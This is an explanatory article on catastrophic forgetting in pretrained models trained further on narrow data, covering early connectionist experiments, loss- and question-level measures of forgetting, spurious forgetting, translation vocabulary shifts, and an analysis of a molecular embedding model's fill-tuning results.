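# Catastrophic forgetting when narrow data is added to a pretrained model

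## Pretraining, continued training and the problem of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier data or tasks when a neural network continues training on new data. Two psychologists described it in 1989 in a network of about a hundred units, and it still occurs in models with billions of parameters. It now typically arises when someone takes a large model pretrained on a very broad collection of text, molecules or sound and trains it a little further on a small collection of their own. The model usually improves on the small collection but may get worse at much else, and how much worse depends on features of the data and the training that researchers are still working out.

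### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The network receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The language models in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 32,000 tokens. A molecule can also be written as tokens, because chemical notations such as SELFIES represent its structure as a string of symbols.

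Pretraining is the first, long training run on a large and varied dataset. It is self-supervised, which means that the correct answers come from the data itself and nobody has to label anything. In next-token prediction, the model is given the beginning of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the token that really came next a probability *p*, the loss at that position is −ln *p*, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.69 nats if *p* is one half, and about 10.4 nats if the model spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens. Pretraining minimises the average of this loss over the whole dataset.

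Masked-token prediction works on the same principle, except that the missing tokens are inside the passage and the model can use the tokens on both sides. In *Refining embeddings with fill-tuning*, Wilson, Pyzer-Knapp and colleagues (2025) worked with SELFIES-TED, a family of molecular models. They masked 15% of the input tokens at random and used the original SELFIES string as the target.

To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. A gradient step then moves all the weights a little the other way:

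θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇J(θₖ)

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. Real optimisers also rescale the step and carry over some momentum from recent ones, but the formula already shows the basic cause of forgetting. J is the loss on the data the program is using now, and no term in the equation stands for anything the model learned earlier.

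Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion weights on 128 billion tokens, in about 61,000 steps of some two million tokens each. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), commercial developers often train on trillions of tokens, and recent production systems have been trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per weight, though about 20 would make the best use of the training compute. The extra training pays for itself because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

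The learning rate usually changes during a run. Bethune and colleagues raised it over the first 0.5% of pretraining, then lowered it along a cosine curve to a hundredth of its peak. When they trained the pretrained models further on specialized data, they used a thirtieth of the peak rate.

An epoch is one pass through a whole dataset. When data are plentiful, a model may see most passages only once, but it sees each example in a small dataset many times. Wilson and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs on just 100 molecules. This repetition can cause overfitting, in which the model memorises the examples. Its loss on them approaches zero, while its loss on unseen examples from the same source falls at first and then rises. Bethune and colleagues kept the model from the point where the loss on unseen examples was lowest. A single run can cause both overfitting to the new data and forgetting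 of the old.

### Reading an embedding out of a model

Many people use a pretrained model only for its embeddings, the vectors it computes for inputs, which other programs can use to classify, search or compare. The network computes a vector for each token, and the method of reducing these to one vector varies by model. The smallest SELFIES-TED model computes 256 numbers per token and projects them onto a single vector of 128 numbers for the molecule. *Spectral Analysis of Molecular Features* (2025) used a pooled vector, which combines the token vectors, from one molecular model and scaled it to unit length. From another model, it used the vector of a special marker token that stands for the whole molecule.

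The pretrained model then stays fixed, and the user trains a small separate model on its vectors. Wilson and colleagues used XGBoost, a method that builds many decision trees, to predict properties such as whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain. The approach works if the pretrained model has placed similar molecules close together. It is attractive because one embedding can serve many unrelated tasks, and general embedding quality is how well it does so. This reuse also makes further training risky, because a change to the weights can shift the vector of every molecule, including those nobody considered when deciding to continue training.

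### Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and mid-training

Developers use several terms loosely for training that follows pretraining. Continued pretraining keeps the self-supervised objective but changes the data, usually to text from a single domain, so that the model learns the domain's vocabulary and facts. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task or domain, usually on a dataset orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining set. The objective may change, as when a model learns to output a label, or stay the same. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model, for example, uses examples of good answers but still trains the model to predict the next token.

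Continued pretraining and fine-tuning overlap. Bethune and colleagues use "finetuning" for next-token training on between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of, for example, legal texts or emails, which Liu and colleagues would call continued pretraining. When Wilson and colleagues continued the masked-token training of SELFIES-TED on 100 molecules from one benchmark, they used the objective of continued pretraining and the data of a typical fine-tuning job. Readers therefore learn rather little from an experiment's label. It is more useful to know what the loss was, how much data there was and whether any of the old data was kept.

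Mid-training falls between pretraining and post-training, the final adaptation to instructions and tasks. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it as a stage that needs an intermediate amount of computation and data and serves purposes such as adding a language, handling longer documents or preparing the model for post-training. The paper acknowledges that no agreed definition exists and traces the term to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. Liu and colleagues distinguish mid-training by its mixture of specialised data with general pretraining data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 as an example, with 30% of the weight on new datasets and 70% on the usual pretraining blend.

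Continued pretraining is then the extreme case, with no general data in the mix. Tu and colleagues add that mid-training inherits the original run's learning-rate schedule, whereas continued pretraining restarts without regard to the optimiser's final state. Mid-training suits the company that built the model and still has the original data, while an outsider with a downloaded model often has only the new data. Keeping old data in the mix, or adding it back, is called replay.

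### Narrow data and off-distribution data

Narrow data come from one task or domain and cover a small part of what the model saw in pretraining. Off-distribution data are unlike the pretraining data, whether or not they are narrow. A specialist's dataset is often both, so the two are easy to confuse, but Wilson and colleagues tested a fairly clean example of each.

Their narrow set consisted of 100 molecules from BACE, a benchmark of compounds that chemists had tested against a single enzyme of interest in Alzheimer's research. Most are ordinary drug-like molecules, which are common in PubChem, one of the two databases used to pretrain the model. The set is narrow because all its molecules come from one area of chemistry. For the other set, the researchers picked 100 random points in the model's embedding space and decoded each one into a SELFIES string. This set was not narrow, since the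 strings had no common theme or task, but the researchers judged that it was probably off-distribution, far from the training data.

Distance from the pretraining data is a matter of degree. Bethune and colleagues used a set of mathematics problems that differed greatly from their pretraining web text and English Wikipedia, which differed rather little, though each was a single source. Liu and colleagues measured such distances by comparing how often each token occurs in two collections. The method takes little computation and needs no model, but it ignores word order, so two texts could score as similar and still differ considerably in meaning. Narrowness and distance may also do harm for different reasons, and an experiment on one cannot establish the effects of the other.

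### The addition experiments

The problem got its name from research in the psychology of memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published an experiment with a network that learned arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe the network as having 28 input units, 50 middle units and 24 output units, with every unit connected to all those in the next layer. Each of the two digits had its own twelve input units, and the other four encoded the operation. A digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve, so the codes for 1 and 2 had two units in common.

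McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the "ones", the 17 sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it made no errors. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding "twos" while still testing it on the ones. Its score on the ones fell to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of this research, reports that the score fell to 20% within five runs, 1% after five more, and 0% by the fifteenth. Performance fell even on 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets, when training on the twos began.

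The network learned all the sums when McCloskey and Cohen mixed the problems and trained on them together, so the forgetting came from the order of training, not from a lack of capacity. They changed the number of middle units, lowered the learning rate, trained longer on the first set and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough. In an older experiment, by contrast, volunteers who learned one list of word pairs and then a competing one forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen simulated that task, the network lost almost all of the old pairs after an amount of new learning that left people with half of them.

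Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with a different task, in which a network studies items one after another and must later recognise them. New learning quickly wiped out well-learned items. Unlike people, the networks also failed to get steadily better at telling studied items from new ones as they learned more. Ratcliff tried several variants, including a network with some prior memory, and none solved both problems.

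Hetherington and Seidenberg disputed the word "catastrophic". They rebuilt the addition network and saw the same collapse, from 16 correct answers out of 16 to 2.8 on average after five epochs of twos. But when they retrained it on the ones, it went from 12.5% correct to 86.3% in three epochs, much faster than it learned a fresh set of threes. Much of the old knowledge was evidently still in the weights, although the test did not detect it. They also thought the strict division into blocks was unrealistic, since schoolchildren keep practising old sums, and they found that a network kept most of the ones if a few were mixed into its later problems. French accepts the point about fast relearning but reports that later work found deeper forgetting.

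A more radical objection is that the network never learned addition. Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, repeated the test with a model of only 16 weights whose structure allowed it to represent the rule for adding binary numbers, including carrying. Training the model on the twos then continued to improve its performance on the ones. This is a rather special case, because the form of the solution was built into the model before training. But it does show that new data need not damage old abilities if both depend on the same rule and the network has found it.

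French describes work by Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington in which interference disappeared once a network had been pretrained on a random sample from a highly regular domain. New examples then resembled what the network already knew, so learning them disturbed little. This seems encouraging for anyone who starts from a broadly pretrained model, but it appears to conflict with Ratcliff's finding that prior memory did not prevent interference. The difference may be that Ratcliff's task involved learning arbitrary items, with few regularities to exploit. If so, pretraining protects a network only when new data follow the old patterns, which off-distribution data by definition do not.

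### Stability and plasticity

French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the same shared weights that make neural networks useful. Because a single set of weights stores everything, the network can generalise from one example to another, but an update for one example also changes its response to others. Such a memory needs plasticity to learn new material and stability to retain old material, and more of one tends to mean less of the other. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, point out that researchers had mostly studied catastrophic forgetting, which results from too much plasticity, separately from entrenchment, which results from too much stability. In entrenchment, whatever the network learned first resists change, and later material is never learned properly. Psychologists have used entrenchment to explain why adults process words from early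 childhood faster than words they learned later.

Mermillod and colleagues could move a network along this scale by changing one setting. In older networks, the size of an update depends on the slope of each unit's response curve. The slope is almost zero when a unit is fully on or fully off, so the unit barely changes even when its output is wrong. Adding a constant of 0.1 to the slope keeps it changeable. In their simulations, the advantage of early words vanished with the constant. Without it, the network became entrenched, the advantage returned, and catastrophic forgetting was much weaker. The constant does not always have this effect, though. An earlier study found that the advantage survived the same adjustment, possibly because its training set was a different size.

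In current models, the learning rate is the bluntest control over the balance between learning and forgetting. At a learning rate of zero, the model neither learns nor forgets. Raising it helps the model learn the new data but also makes it more likely to lose old abilities, and training for more steps has roughly the same effect.

### A large model and a little data

Bethune and colleagues designed their experiments around the situation in which most people now face this tension, where an organisation has a general language model and a modest amount of its own material, such as internal documentation on one subject. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of new material, which they estimate as 300 to 60,000 book pages. Their largest model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, so the new material amounted to between 0.0003% and 0.03% of that. Even this little data can do damage,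 because its effect during continued training depends on its share of the current gradient steps, which is 100% unless other data is mixed in.

Pretraining from scratch with the special data included would cost most organisations far too much, and few of them have the original training set. They can instead continue training the existing model, choosing the number of steps, the learning rate, which weights to update, and what other data to include. They want to lower the loss on their own documents without raising it on everything else. A chemistry group that wants to update a molecular embedding model with a hundred new measurements is in much the same position, with the added difficulty that its other prediction programs already depend on the old model's vectors.

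## What counts as forgetting and how it is measured

Anyone who continues training a model on their own data needs to measure both what the model gained on that data and what it lost elsewhere. Researchers do this by testing the model before and after the new training. They may measure its loss on unseen text, its accuracy on benchmark questions, or the scores of simple classifiers built on its embeddings. The choice matters because the same model can improve on one of these measures and get worse on another.

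### Loss on old and new text

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, define learning and forgetting with the loss that pretraining minimises:

learning = L_before(new) − L_after(new)

forgetting = (1/n) Σ [L_after(d) − L_before(d)]

L is the average loss per token, in nats, on held-out text. Learning is the fall in L on the new domain, and forgetting is the mean rise in L across the n old domains. Forgetting is negative if training on the new data also lowers the mean loss on the old domains.

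Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million weights, on 40 million tokens from one new domain at a time. Its mean loss on the old domains rose by 0.043 nats after mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. Because the loss is logarithmic, these rises mean that the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell to about 96% of its earlier value after mathematics and about 52% after Korean.

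These figures depend on the training recipe as well as the data. A smaller model, Pythia-160M, lost 3.1 nats at the learning rate at which it learned the most Korean, but less than 1.5 at a tenth of that rate. The figures also depend on the choice of old domains. Pythia's pretraining data is public, so Han and colleagues could sample it directly, but for models with undisclosed data they had to use similar text instead.

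Averaging the loss over old data hides some forgetting, because a forgotten date makes only a few tokens among thousands harder to predict, and an improvement in one old domain can cancel a decline in another. A higher loss also doesn't show whether the model lost facts, grammar or only a preference for certain words.

### Accuracy, question by question

Benchmark accuracy is closer to what users notice, and forgetting is usually measured as the drop in the percentage of correct answers. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that this is also an average, and that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the model's answers to each question before and after the new training. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer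 (BT) is the share that went from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is BT − F, so a model with 10% of each has the same accuracy as before, although 20% of its answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Lucky guesses inflate both counts. Two programs that guess at random on yes/no questions would show 25% forgetting between them. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. A guess is then wrong with probability (k − 1)/k, so if the accuracy is a, lucky guesses account for (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions. A question counts as forgotten by chance when the model guessed it correctly before and got it wrong afterwards:

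F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract F_chance from F and set any negative result to zero. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no answer changes from wrong to right. Then F is 10%, F_chance is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, and the corrected figure is 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not follow from its formula. The model truly knew about 73% of the answers at the start, so it could forget at most that much.

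The correction also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A fine-tuned model probably repeats many of the original's guesses, in which case the correction subtracts too much. Harmon and colleagues checked it against a stricter count, which required the same result in two of three test runs, and found the same trends.

### Classifiers built on an embedding

When a model is used only for its embeddings, researchers measure forgetting by training the same small classifiers on embeddings from the old and new versions and comparing the scores. A fall in the average score counts as a loss of general embedding quality.

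This test can miss damage that matters in practice. If continued training only rotated every vector in the same way, a linear classifier trained afresh on the rotated vectors would score as well as before, but one that a chemistry group had trained on the old vectors would fail. XGBoost, which Wilson and colleagues used, splits the data on one coordinate at a time, so its score could change after a rotation even though the vectors hold the same information. No test can detect losses on tasks it doesn't include.

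Even the ranking of two embedding models can depend on the test. In *The Resolution Blind Spot*, Zhang and Fan (2026) compared a small and a large version of a Chinese text-embedding model on a collection of course material. When they searched for each passage using its first 60 characters, the small version ranked the right passage first 88.7% of the time and the large one 79.0%. On 934 questions like those students might ask, the small version scored 87.9% and the large one 88.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

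### Overfitting and temporary dips

Overfitting, like forgetting, raises the loss on unseen text, but with overfitting the text comes from the new domain. When Zhang and Fan fine-tuned a language model for three epochs, its loss on unseen examples of the new material rose from 1.559 to 1.565 to 1.622. This is the rising arm of the U-shaped curve that Bethune and colleagues describe. It doesn't show what happened to the model's other abilities, which only a test on old domains can measure. Stopping earlier prevents overfitting but may do little to preserve old abilities, which a model can lose within the first few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

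A model can also lose ability early in continued pretraining and regain it later. In *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained OpenLlama-3B, a 3-billion-weight model, on 50 billion further tokens of medical text and tested it on four sets of medical questions every 5 billion tokens. Average accuracy started at 36.2%, fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and finished slightly higher, at 37.4%. Accuracy on common-sense questions also followed a V shape. The loss on Wikipedia text about medical terms fell steadily throughout, so a researcher who tracked only that loss would have missed the dip.

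Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in TinyLlama-1.1B's medical scores and in OpenLlama-3B's legal scores after training on legal text. They also saw it when they trained Pythia-410M on 100 billion tokens of newer general web text, so the pattern is not limited to narrow data.

Guo and colleagues call the dip a stability gap, a term from research on image classifiers. In this explanation, each update combines a gradient for learning new material with one for keeping the old, and the first dominates early in training. The explanation originally applied to training that included old data, which these runs did not, but they argue that the general language in medical text takes the place of that old data.

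Their evidence for this is rather indirect. At first, the weights in the bottom five layers changed over 1.35 times as much, relative to their size, as those in the top five. The learning rate may be another cause. It rose to its peak over the first tenth of the run, the first 5 billion tokens, and Guo and colleagues found that too high a rate damages general ability.

To remedy this, they trained for several epochs on a subset of 5 billion tokens instead of once on all 50 billion, chose the passages that most resembled medical reference text, and kept the proportions of the original pretraining mixture, replacing only its general web text with medical text. OpenLlama-3B then reached 40.7% after 20 billion tokens of training. The method worked less well on Llama-3-8B, whose pretraining mixture is not public. Its medical scores fell slightly after continued pretraining and improved only after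 further fine-tuning on the medical tasks.

The amount of forgetting depends on when it is measured, because performance on the original data dips before it begins to recover. A company with 50 billion tokens can train through the dip, which mostly just wastes computing time. A group with 30 million tokens may finish training before any recovery begins, and so deploy the model when its performance on the original data is lowest.

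### Knowledge the model can no longer use

A wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is gone, as the fast relearning in Hetherington and Seidenberg's addition network showed. In language models, a different prompt can sometimes restore an ability. According to Harmon and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it has been given and does not erase its capabilities.

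Harmon and colleagues found that models trained further on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested in a chat format with no examples. Some answered a factual question with a program that stored the answer in a variable and printed it, which the marking software could not read. The same models showed much less forgetting when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of loss. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes, and pretrained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about these same people, which taught it a format but no new facts. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had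 never encountered. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original 100,000 people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To test whether the facts had survived, the researchers retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the first group, then tested it on the other half, whose birthdays the retraining could not have taught it. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% when the retraining began within the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% when it began at the end. Most of the loss was therefore a loss of access to the facts, though the last few points may be real erasure.

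This case is fairly favourable for recovery, because the new people had nothing in common with the old ones and the repair used a large share of the original questions. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) finds such damage in the first few tokens of a response, and infers that retraining only the output layers should repair it. Some damage seems harder to undo. Han and colleagues edited the output weights that had drifted during training on new domains, and recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten.

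Users lose access to a fact the model cannot produce, whether training erased it or only made it harder to elicit, but the effort needed to recover it differs greatly between the two cases. People who use only embeddings have fewer ways to recover it, since they cannot add helpful examples to a prompt and must usually keep the vectors they get.

Models can also forget safety behaviour. Chat models learn to decline harmful requests late in training, and Zheng and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that a very small amount of later fine-tuning can undo this. A similarly brief retraining on refusals restored almost all of the behaviour, so it had become inaccessible rather than disappeared. Harmon and colleagues measured a related loss with multiple-choice questions on ethics, truthfulness and safety. Three models that had trained heavily on mathematical or code reasoning forgot 12% to 20%,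 and the others less than 9%. These questions do not measure how a model behaves in conversation, so anyone who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose has good reason to repeat its full safety tests.

### Changes of vocabulary

Translation scores such as BLEU count how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. If training on subtitles teaches a model to write "fall" where the reference has "autumn", the score drops although the translation is still correct. The loss on old text has the same weakness, because it rises when the model gives "autumn" a lower probability.

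In *Domain adapted machine translation*, Saunders and DeNeefe (2024) investigated how much of the measured forgetting consists of such changes. They fine-tuned a German–English model on five specialised collections and an English–Japanese model on three, for 20,000 steps each. The drop in BLEU on general news text ranged from 2.0 points after training on Wikipedia articles about Kyoto to 22.3 points after training on the Koran.

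They then counted, sentence by sentence, the reference tokens that the original model had produced and the adapted model no longer did. These made up 25% of all reference tokens after training on the Koran and 7% after training on legal texts. Tokens absent from the new data were lost more often, at a rate of 60% after the Koran training. These rates did not correlate significantly with the drops in BLEU or in COMET, a score computed by a neural network, so the usual scores are a poor guide to how much a model's vocabulary has changed.

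Many of the replacements were harmless, such as "plane" for "aircraft", but others changed the meaning. After training on medical text, the model wrote "million" for "billion". After training on the Koran, it wrote "month" for "week" and replaced "England" with "United Kingdom" in 10 of 14 places. The token count cannot distinguish harmless replacements from those that change the meaning because it also relies on a single reference, so Saunders and DeNeefe had to read the replacements. Their examples do not support assuming that a vocabulary shift is harmless.

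### When the measures disagree

The fine-tuning project that Zhang and Fan analysed shows how far the measures can diverge. They had adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model that already followed instructions, to answer computer science questions in Chinese. They trained it on a laptop with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen original weights at low precision to save memory. They built the deployed version in stages, continuing from earlier adapted versions and updating the weights after every example.

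They first judged the results by character F1, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's characters match those of a reference answer. The original model scored 0.292 and the deployed one 0.506. Later they tested both on 1,359 four-option questions on computer science and related mathematics, after checking that the questions were not in the training data. The original model answered 70.86% correctly and the deployed one 67.92%. The version with the highest character F1 on a set of difficult topics, 0.5435, had the lowest accuracy, 67.11%. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to write like the textbook answers, but it also lost some of its knowledge of the subject.

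A question-by-question comparison shows that the deployed model got 135 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 95 right that the original had missed. In Harmon and colleagues' terms, that is 9.9% forgetting and 7.0% backward transfer before the correction for guessing. The forgetting is more than three times the net drop of 2.9 points.

The loss on the same questions fell from 2.03 nats to 0.99, even though the fine-tuned model answered more of them wrongly. The original model chose correctly 71% of the time, but its loss was higher than the 1.39 nats it would have scored by giving each of the four options equal probability. This happened because it put nearly all the probability on one option even when that option was wrong, which raises the loss sharply. Fine-tuning spread the probability more evenly, which lowered the loss.

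It is debatable whether this loss counts as forgetting, because the questions come from the same broad field as the training data and are hardly an old domain in Han and colleagues' sense. But the model did lose answers it had known, and some of the worst losses were in subjects that the training covered. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.1% on computer networks and by about four points on machine learning, the largest subject in the training set. Zhang and Fan scored only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a failure to reply in the right format cannot directly explain the drop. They did not try to repair the model, so some of the lost knowledge may still be in it but inaccessible. The experiment covers one model family and one field, and its statistical tests account for the choice of questions but not for differences between training runs.

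A version trained afresh from the original model scored 70.79%, practically the same as before any fine-tuning. It also had larger LoRA additions, updates based on eight examples at a time and different data, so the comparison does not show which of these changes prevented the forgetting. The team discarded this version at the time, after another language model compared its answers with the deployed model's on 144 questions and the result was a 61 to 61 tie. Zhang and Fan calculate that a comparison of that size can reliably detect only win rates at least about 13 percentage points above 50%.

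### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied their question-by-question count to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pairing a released model with the one its developers had started from. They used about 100 sets of questions and called corrected forgetting low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20% and high above that. Two of the model families, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, came from continued pretraining of the general Qwen2.5 models on large collections of code and mathematics. The table gives the totals for these two families over all subjects. The fourth column divides forgetting by the share of answers that the original model truly knew.

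| Model | Forgetting | Most it could forget | Share of known answers forgotten | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 6.8% | 50.9% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6% | 60.4% | 13% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.0% | 71.8% | 11% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4% | 74.6% | 9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 60.4% | 21% | 6.3% |

Forgetting was low in the code models and moderate in the mathematics model, which lost most in the liberal arts (20.0%) and in questions on culture (17.8%). Harmon and colleagues report that larger models forget less. In the code models, the share of known answers that were forgotten falls steadily with size, but the raw totals do not.

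Some of this may still be a problem of format. On mathematics problems that require a written answer, the mathematics model lost 7.0% out of a possible 12.8% and gained only 4.5%, yet training on mathematics probably did not make it worse at mathematics. These figures also describe a company's finished products, and Harmon and colleagues had no control over how much general text the developers kept in the training mix. The figures therefore cannot show what would happen to a model trained on narrow data alone.

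The comparison of models trained to reason step by step comes closer to that situation. Models trained on one or two subjects generally forgot more than those trained on a mixture. An 8-billion-weight model trained on mathematics forgot the most, losing 28.8% out of a possible 54.5%. Models trained on small sets of worked reasoning also lost less, only 2.6% to 7.7%, and Harmon and colleagues conclude that a little careful training leaves most earlier knowledge intact. However, those sets contained the kind of text that an instruction-following model can already write, so the result may not carry over to small sets of unfamiliar data.

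## One hundred added molecules: a test of random and task-specific data

Wilson and colleagues continued training a pretrained SELFIES-TED model on sets of about a hundred unfamiliar molecules, without any of the old data, then tested how well its embedding served four prediction tasks. The average score fell by 0.2% when the molecules came from random points in the embedding space and by 1.3% when they came from one of the four tasks. It rose by 0.75% with a set built using fill-tuning, the researchers' own method. These averages fit the common view that narrow data harm a general model, but they come from single runs, and one task with very few positive examples accounted for nearly all of the decline.

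### The model and its training objective

Priyadarsini, Takeda and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-BART*, describe an early version of SELFIES-TED, which they developed at IBM Research. Its encoder reads a whole SELFIES string in both directions and turns it into vectors, and its decoder writes a string from those vectors one token at a time. The decoder has to reproduce the original string from the masked copy that the encoder read, and the loss is

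L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(Yₜ | Y₁ … Yₜ₋₁, X; θ)

where Y is the original string, X the masked copy and θ the weights. At each position the decoder has the damaged copy of the whole molecule and all the correct tokens so far.

A decoder can turn any point in the embedding space into a molecule. SELFIES strings are designed to always describe valid molecules, so even a random point gives one, though it may look nothing like a drug. The objective uses no labels. When Wilson and colleagues trained the model on molecules from BACE, the enzyme benchmark, the data included the molecules' structures but not which of them act on the enzyme. The model could learn what such molecules look like, but nothing directly about the property that the classifier would later predict.

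The model they studied most closely is the smallest of the family, with 2.2 million weights. They say it was trained on 8 billion molecules, but IBM's *Materials* collection, where users download the model, lists "more than 1 billion" from the ZINC-22 database with SMILES enumeration. Enumeration means writing the same molecule as several equivalent strings, so the larger figure may count strings rather than distinct molecules. Adding 100 molecules to 8 billion adds only one for every 80 million, but the model trained on the new ones alone for up to 50 epochs, or 5,000 presentations.

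### Four tests and one score

The four tasks come from *MoleculeNet* (2017), a benchmark collection. BACE (1,513 molecules) covers binding to an Alzheimer's-related enzyme, BBBP (2,039) covers whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain, ClinTox (1,478) covers toxicity in clinical trials, and HIV (41,127) covers whether a molecule stops the virus from replicating. For each task, Wilson and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier on the embedding and scored it by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

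A classifier of this kind gives every molecule a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a molecule counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more of the true positives but also lets in more false ones. The ROC curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly let in, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive molecule scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

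AUC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × ties) / (positives × negatives)

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC suits lopsided datasets, where plain accuracy is misleading. A program that labeled every ClinTox molecule harmless would be right 92% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

### The five additions

Wilson and colleagues trained five versions of the model, each starting from the same pretrained weights and continuing with the same masked-token objective. The first was trained on 100 decoded random points, and the second on 100 molecules from the BACE training data. The third was trained on a combined set of 100 training molecules from each of the four tasks. The fourth used the same samples in four separate training runs, one task after another. The fifth was trained on the 100 molecules chosen by fill-tuning.

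The table gives the AUC after each addition, with the percentage change from the original model in brackets. The last two columns give the average change across all four tasks and the average without ClinTox.

| Added data | BACE | BBBP | ClinTox | HIV | Mean change | Mean without ClinTox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.8540 | 0.9057 | 0.8805 | 0.7589 | | |
| Random | 0.8558 (+0.2) | 0.9073 (+0.2) | 0.8751 (−0.6) | 0.7553 (−0.5) | −0.2 | 0.0 |
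| BACE only | 0.8573 (+0.4) | 0.9000 (−0.6) | 0.8391 (−4.7) | 0.7569 (−0.3) | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Combined | 0.8448 (−1.1) | 0.9064 (+0.1) | 0.7994 (−9.2) | 0.7623 (+0.5) | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Sequential | 0.8705 (+1.9) | 0.8953 (−1.2) | 0.8544 (−3.0) | 0.7677 (+1.2) | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Fill-tuned | 0.8742 (+2.4) | 0.9112 (+0.6) | 0.8763 (−0.5) | 0.7627 (+0.5) | +0.75 | +1.2 |

### The authors' account of the damage

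Wilson and colleagues write that the random molecules slightly reduced performance on all four tasks, but their table shows a reduction on only two. ClinTox and HIV fell by 0.6% and 0.5%, while BACE and BBBP each rose by 0.2%. Changes this small, in both directions, are about what one would expect if the extra training had only slightly changed the weights. Wilson and colleagues attribute the reduction to training that emphasized data probably far from the original training data, which degraded the part of the embedding that the tasks rely on. This explanation is plausible, since the gradient during those 50 epochs came entirely from odd molecules, but the experiment found very little degradation to explain.

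The case against task-specific data looks stronger. Training on BACE molecules raised the BACE score by only 0.4% and lowered the other three, as most people expect from fine-tuning. Fill-tuning, which used no BACE molecules, raised the BACE score six times as much. Two of the three losses were well under 1%.

The combined set fits the expected pattern less well. It included 100 molecules each from BACE and ClinTox, yet performance fell by 1.1% on BACE and by 9.2% on ClinTox, the largest loss in the experiment. Wilson and colleagues warn that improving a model on a given task makes it worse at out-of-distribution tasks, those unlike the added data, but ClinTox molecules made up a quarter of the data added here.

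The comparison between combined and sequential training is also odd. In the addition experiments of 1989, mixing the problems prevented the forgetting. In the molecular experiment, however, training on the four tasks one after another gave better scores on BACE, ClinTox and HIV than training on them together. If the runs followed the order in which Wilson and colleagues list the tasks, BACE came first and had the most time to be forgotten, yet it gained 1.9%, which interference between blocks does not predict.

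Unequal amounts of training may be part of the reason. Wilson and colleagues say they designed the baselines to match fill-tuning in size, but the combined set they describe has 400 molecules. At the same batch size and number of epochs, it would have taken four times as many gradient steps as a 100-molecule set. They do not give the batch size or the learning rate, which strongly affects how much a model forgets. They also do not say which molecules they used for the validation loss that helped them pick the best checkpoint. A lower learning rate might have eliminated the harm from the combined set, or a higher one might have turned the random set's small changes into large losses.

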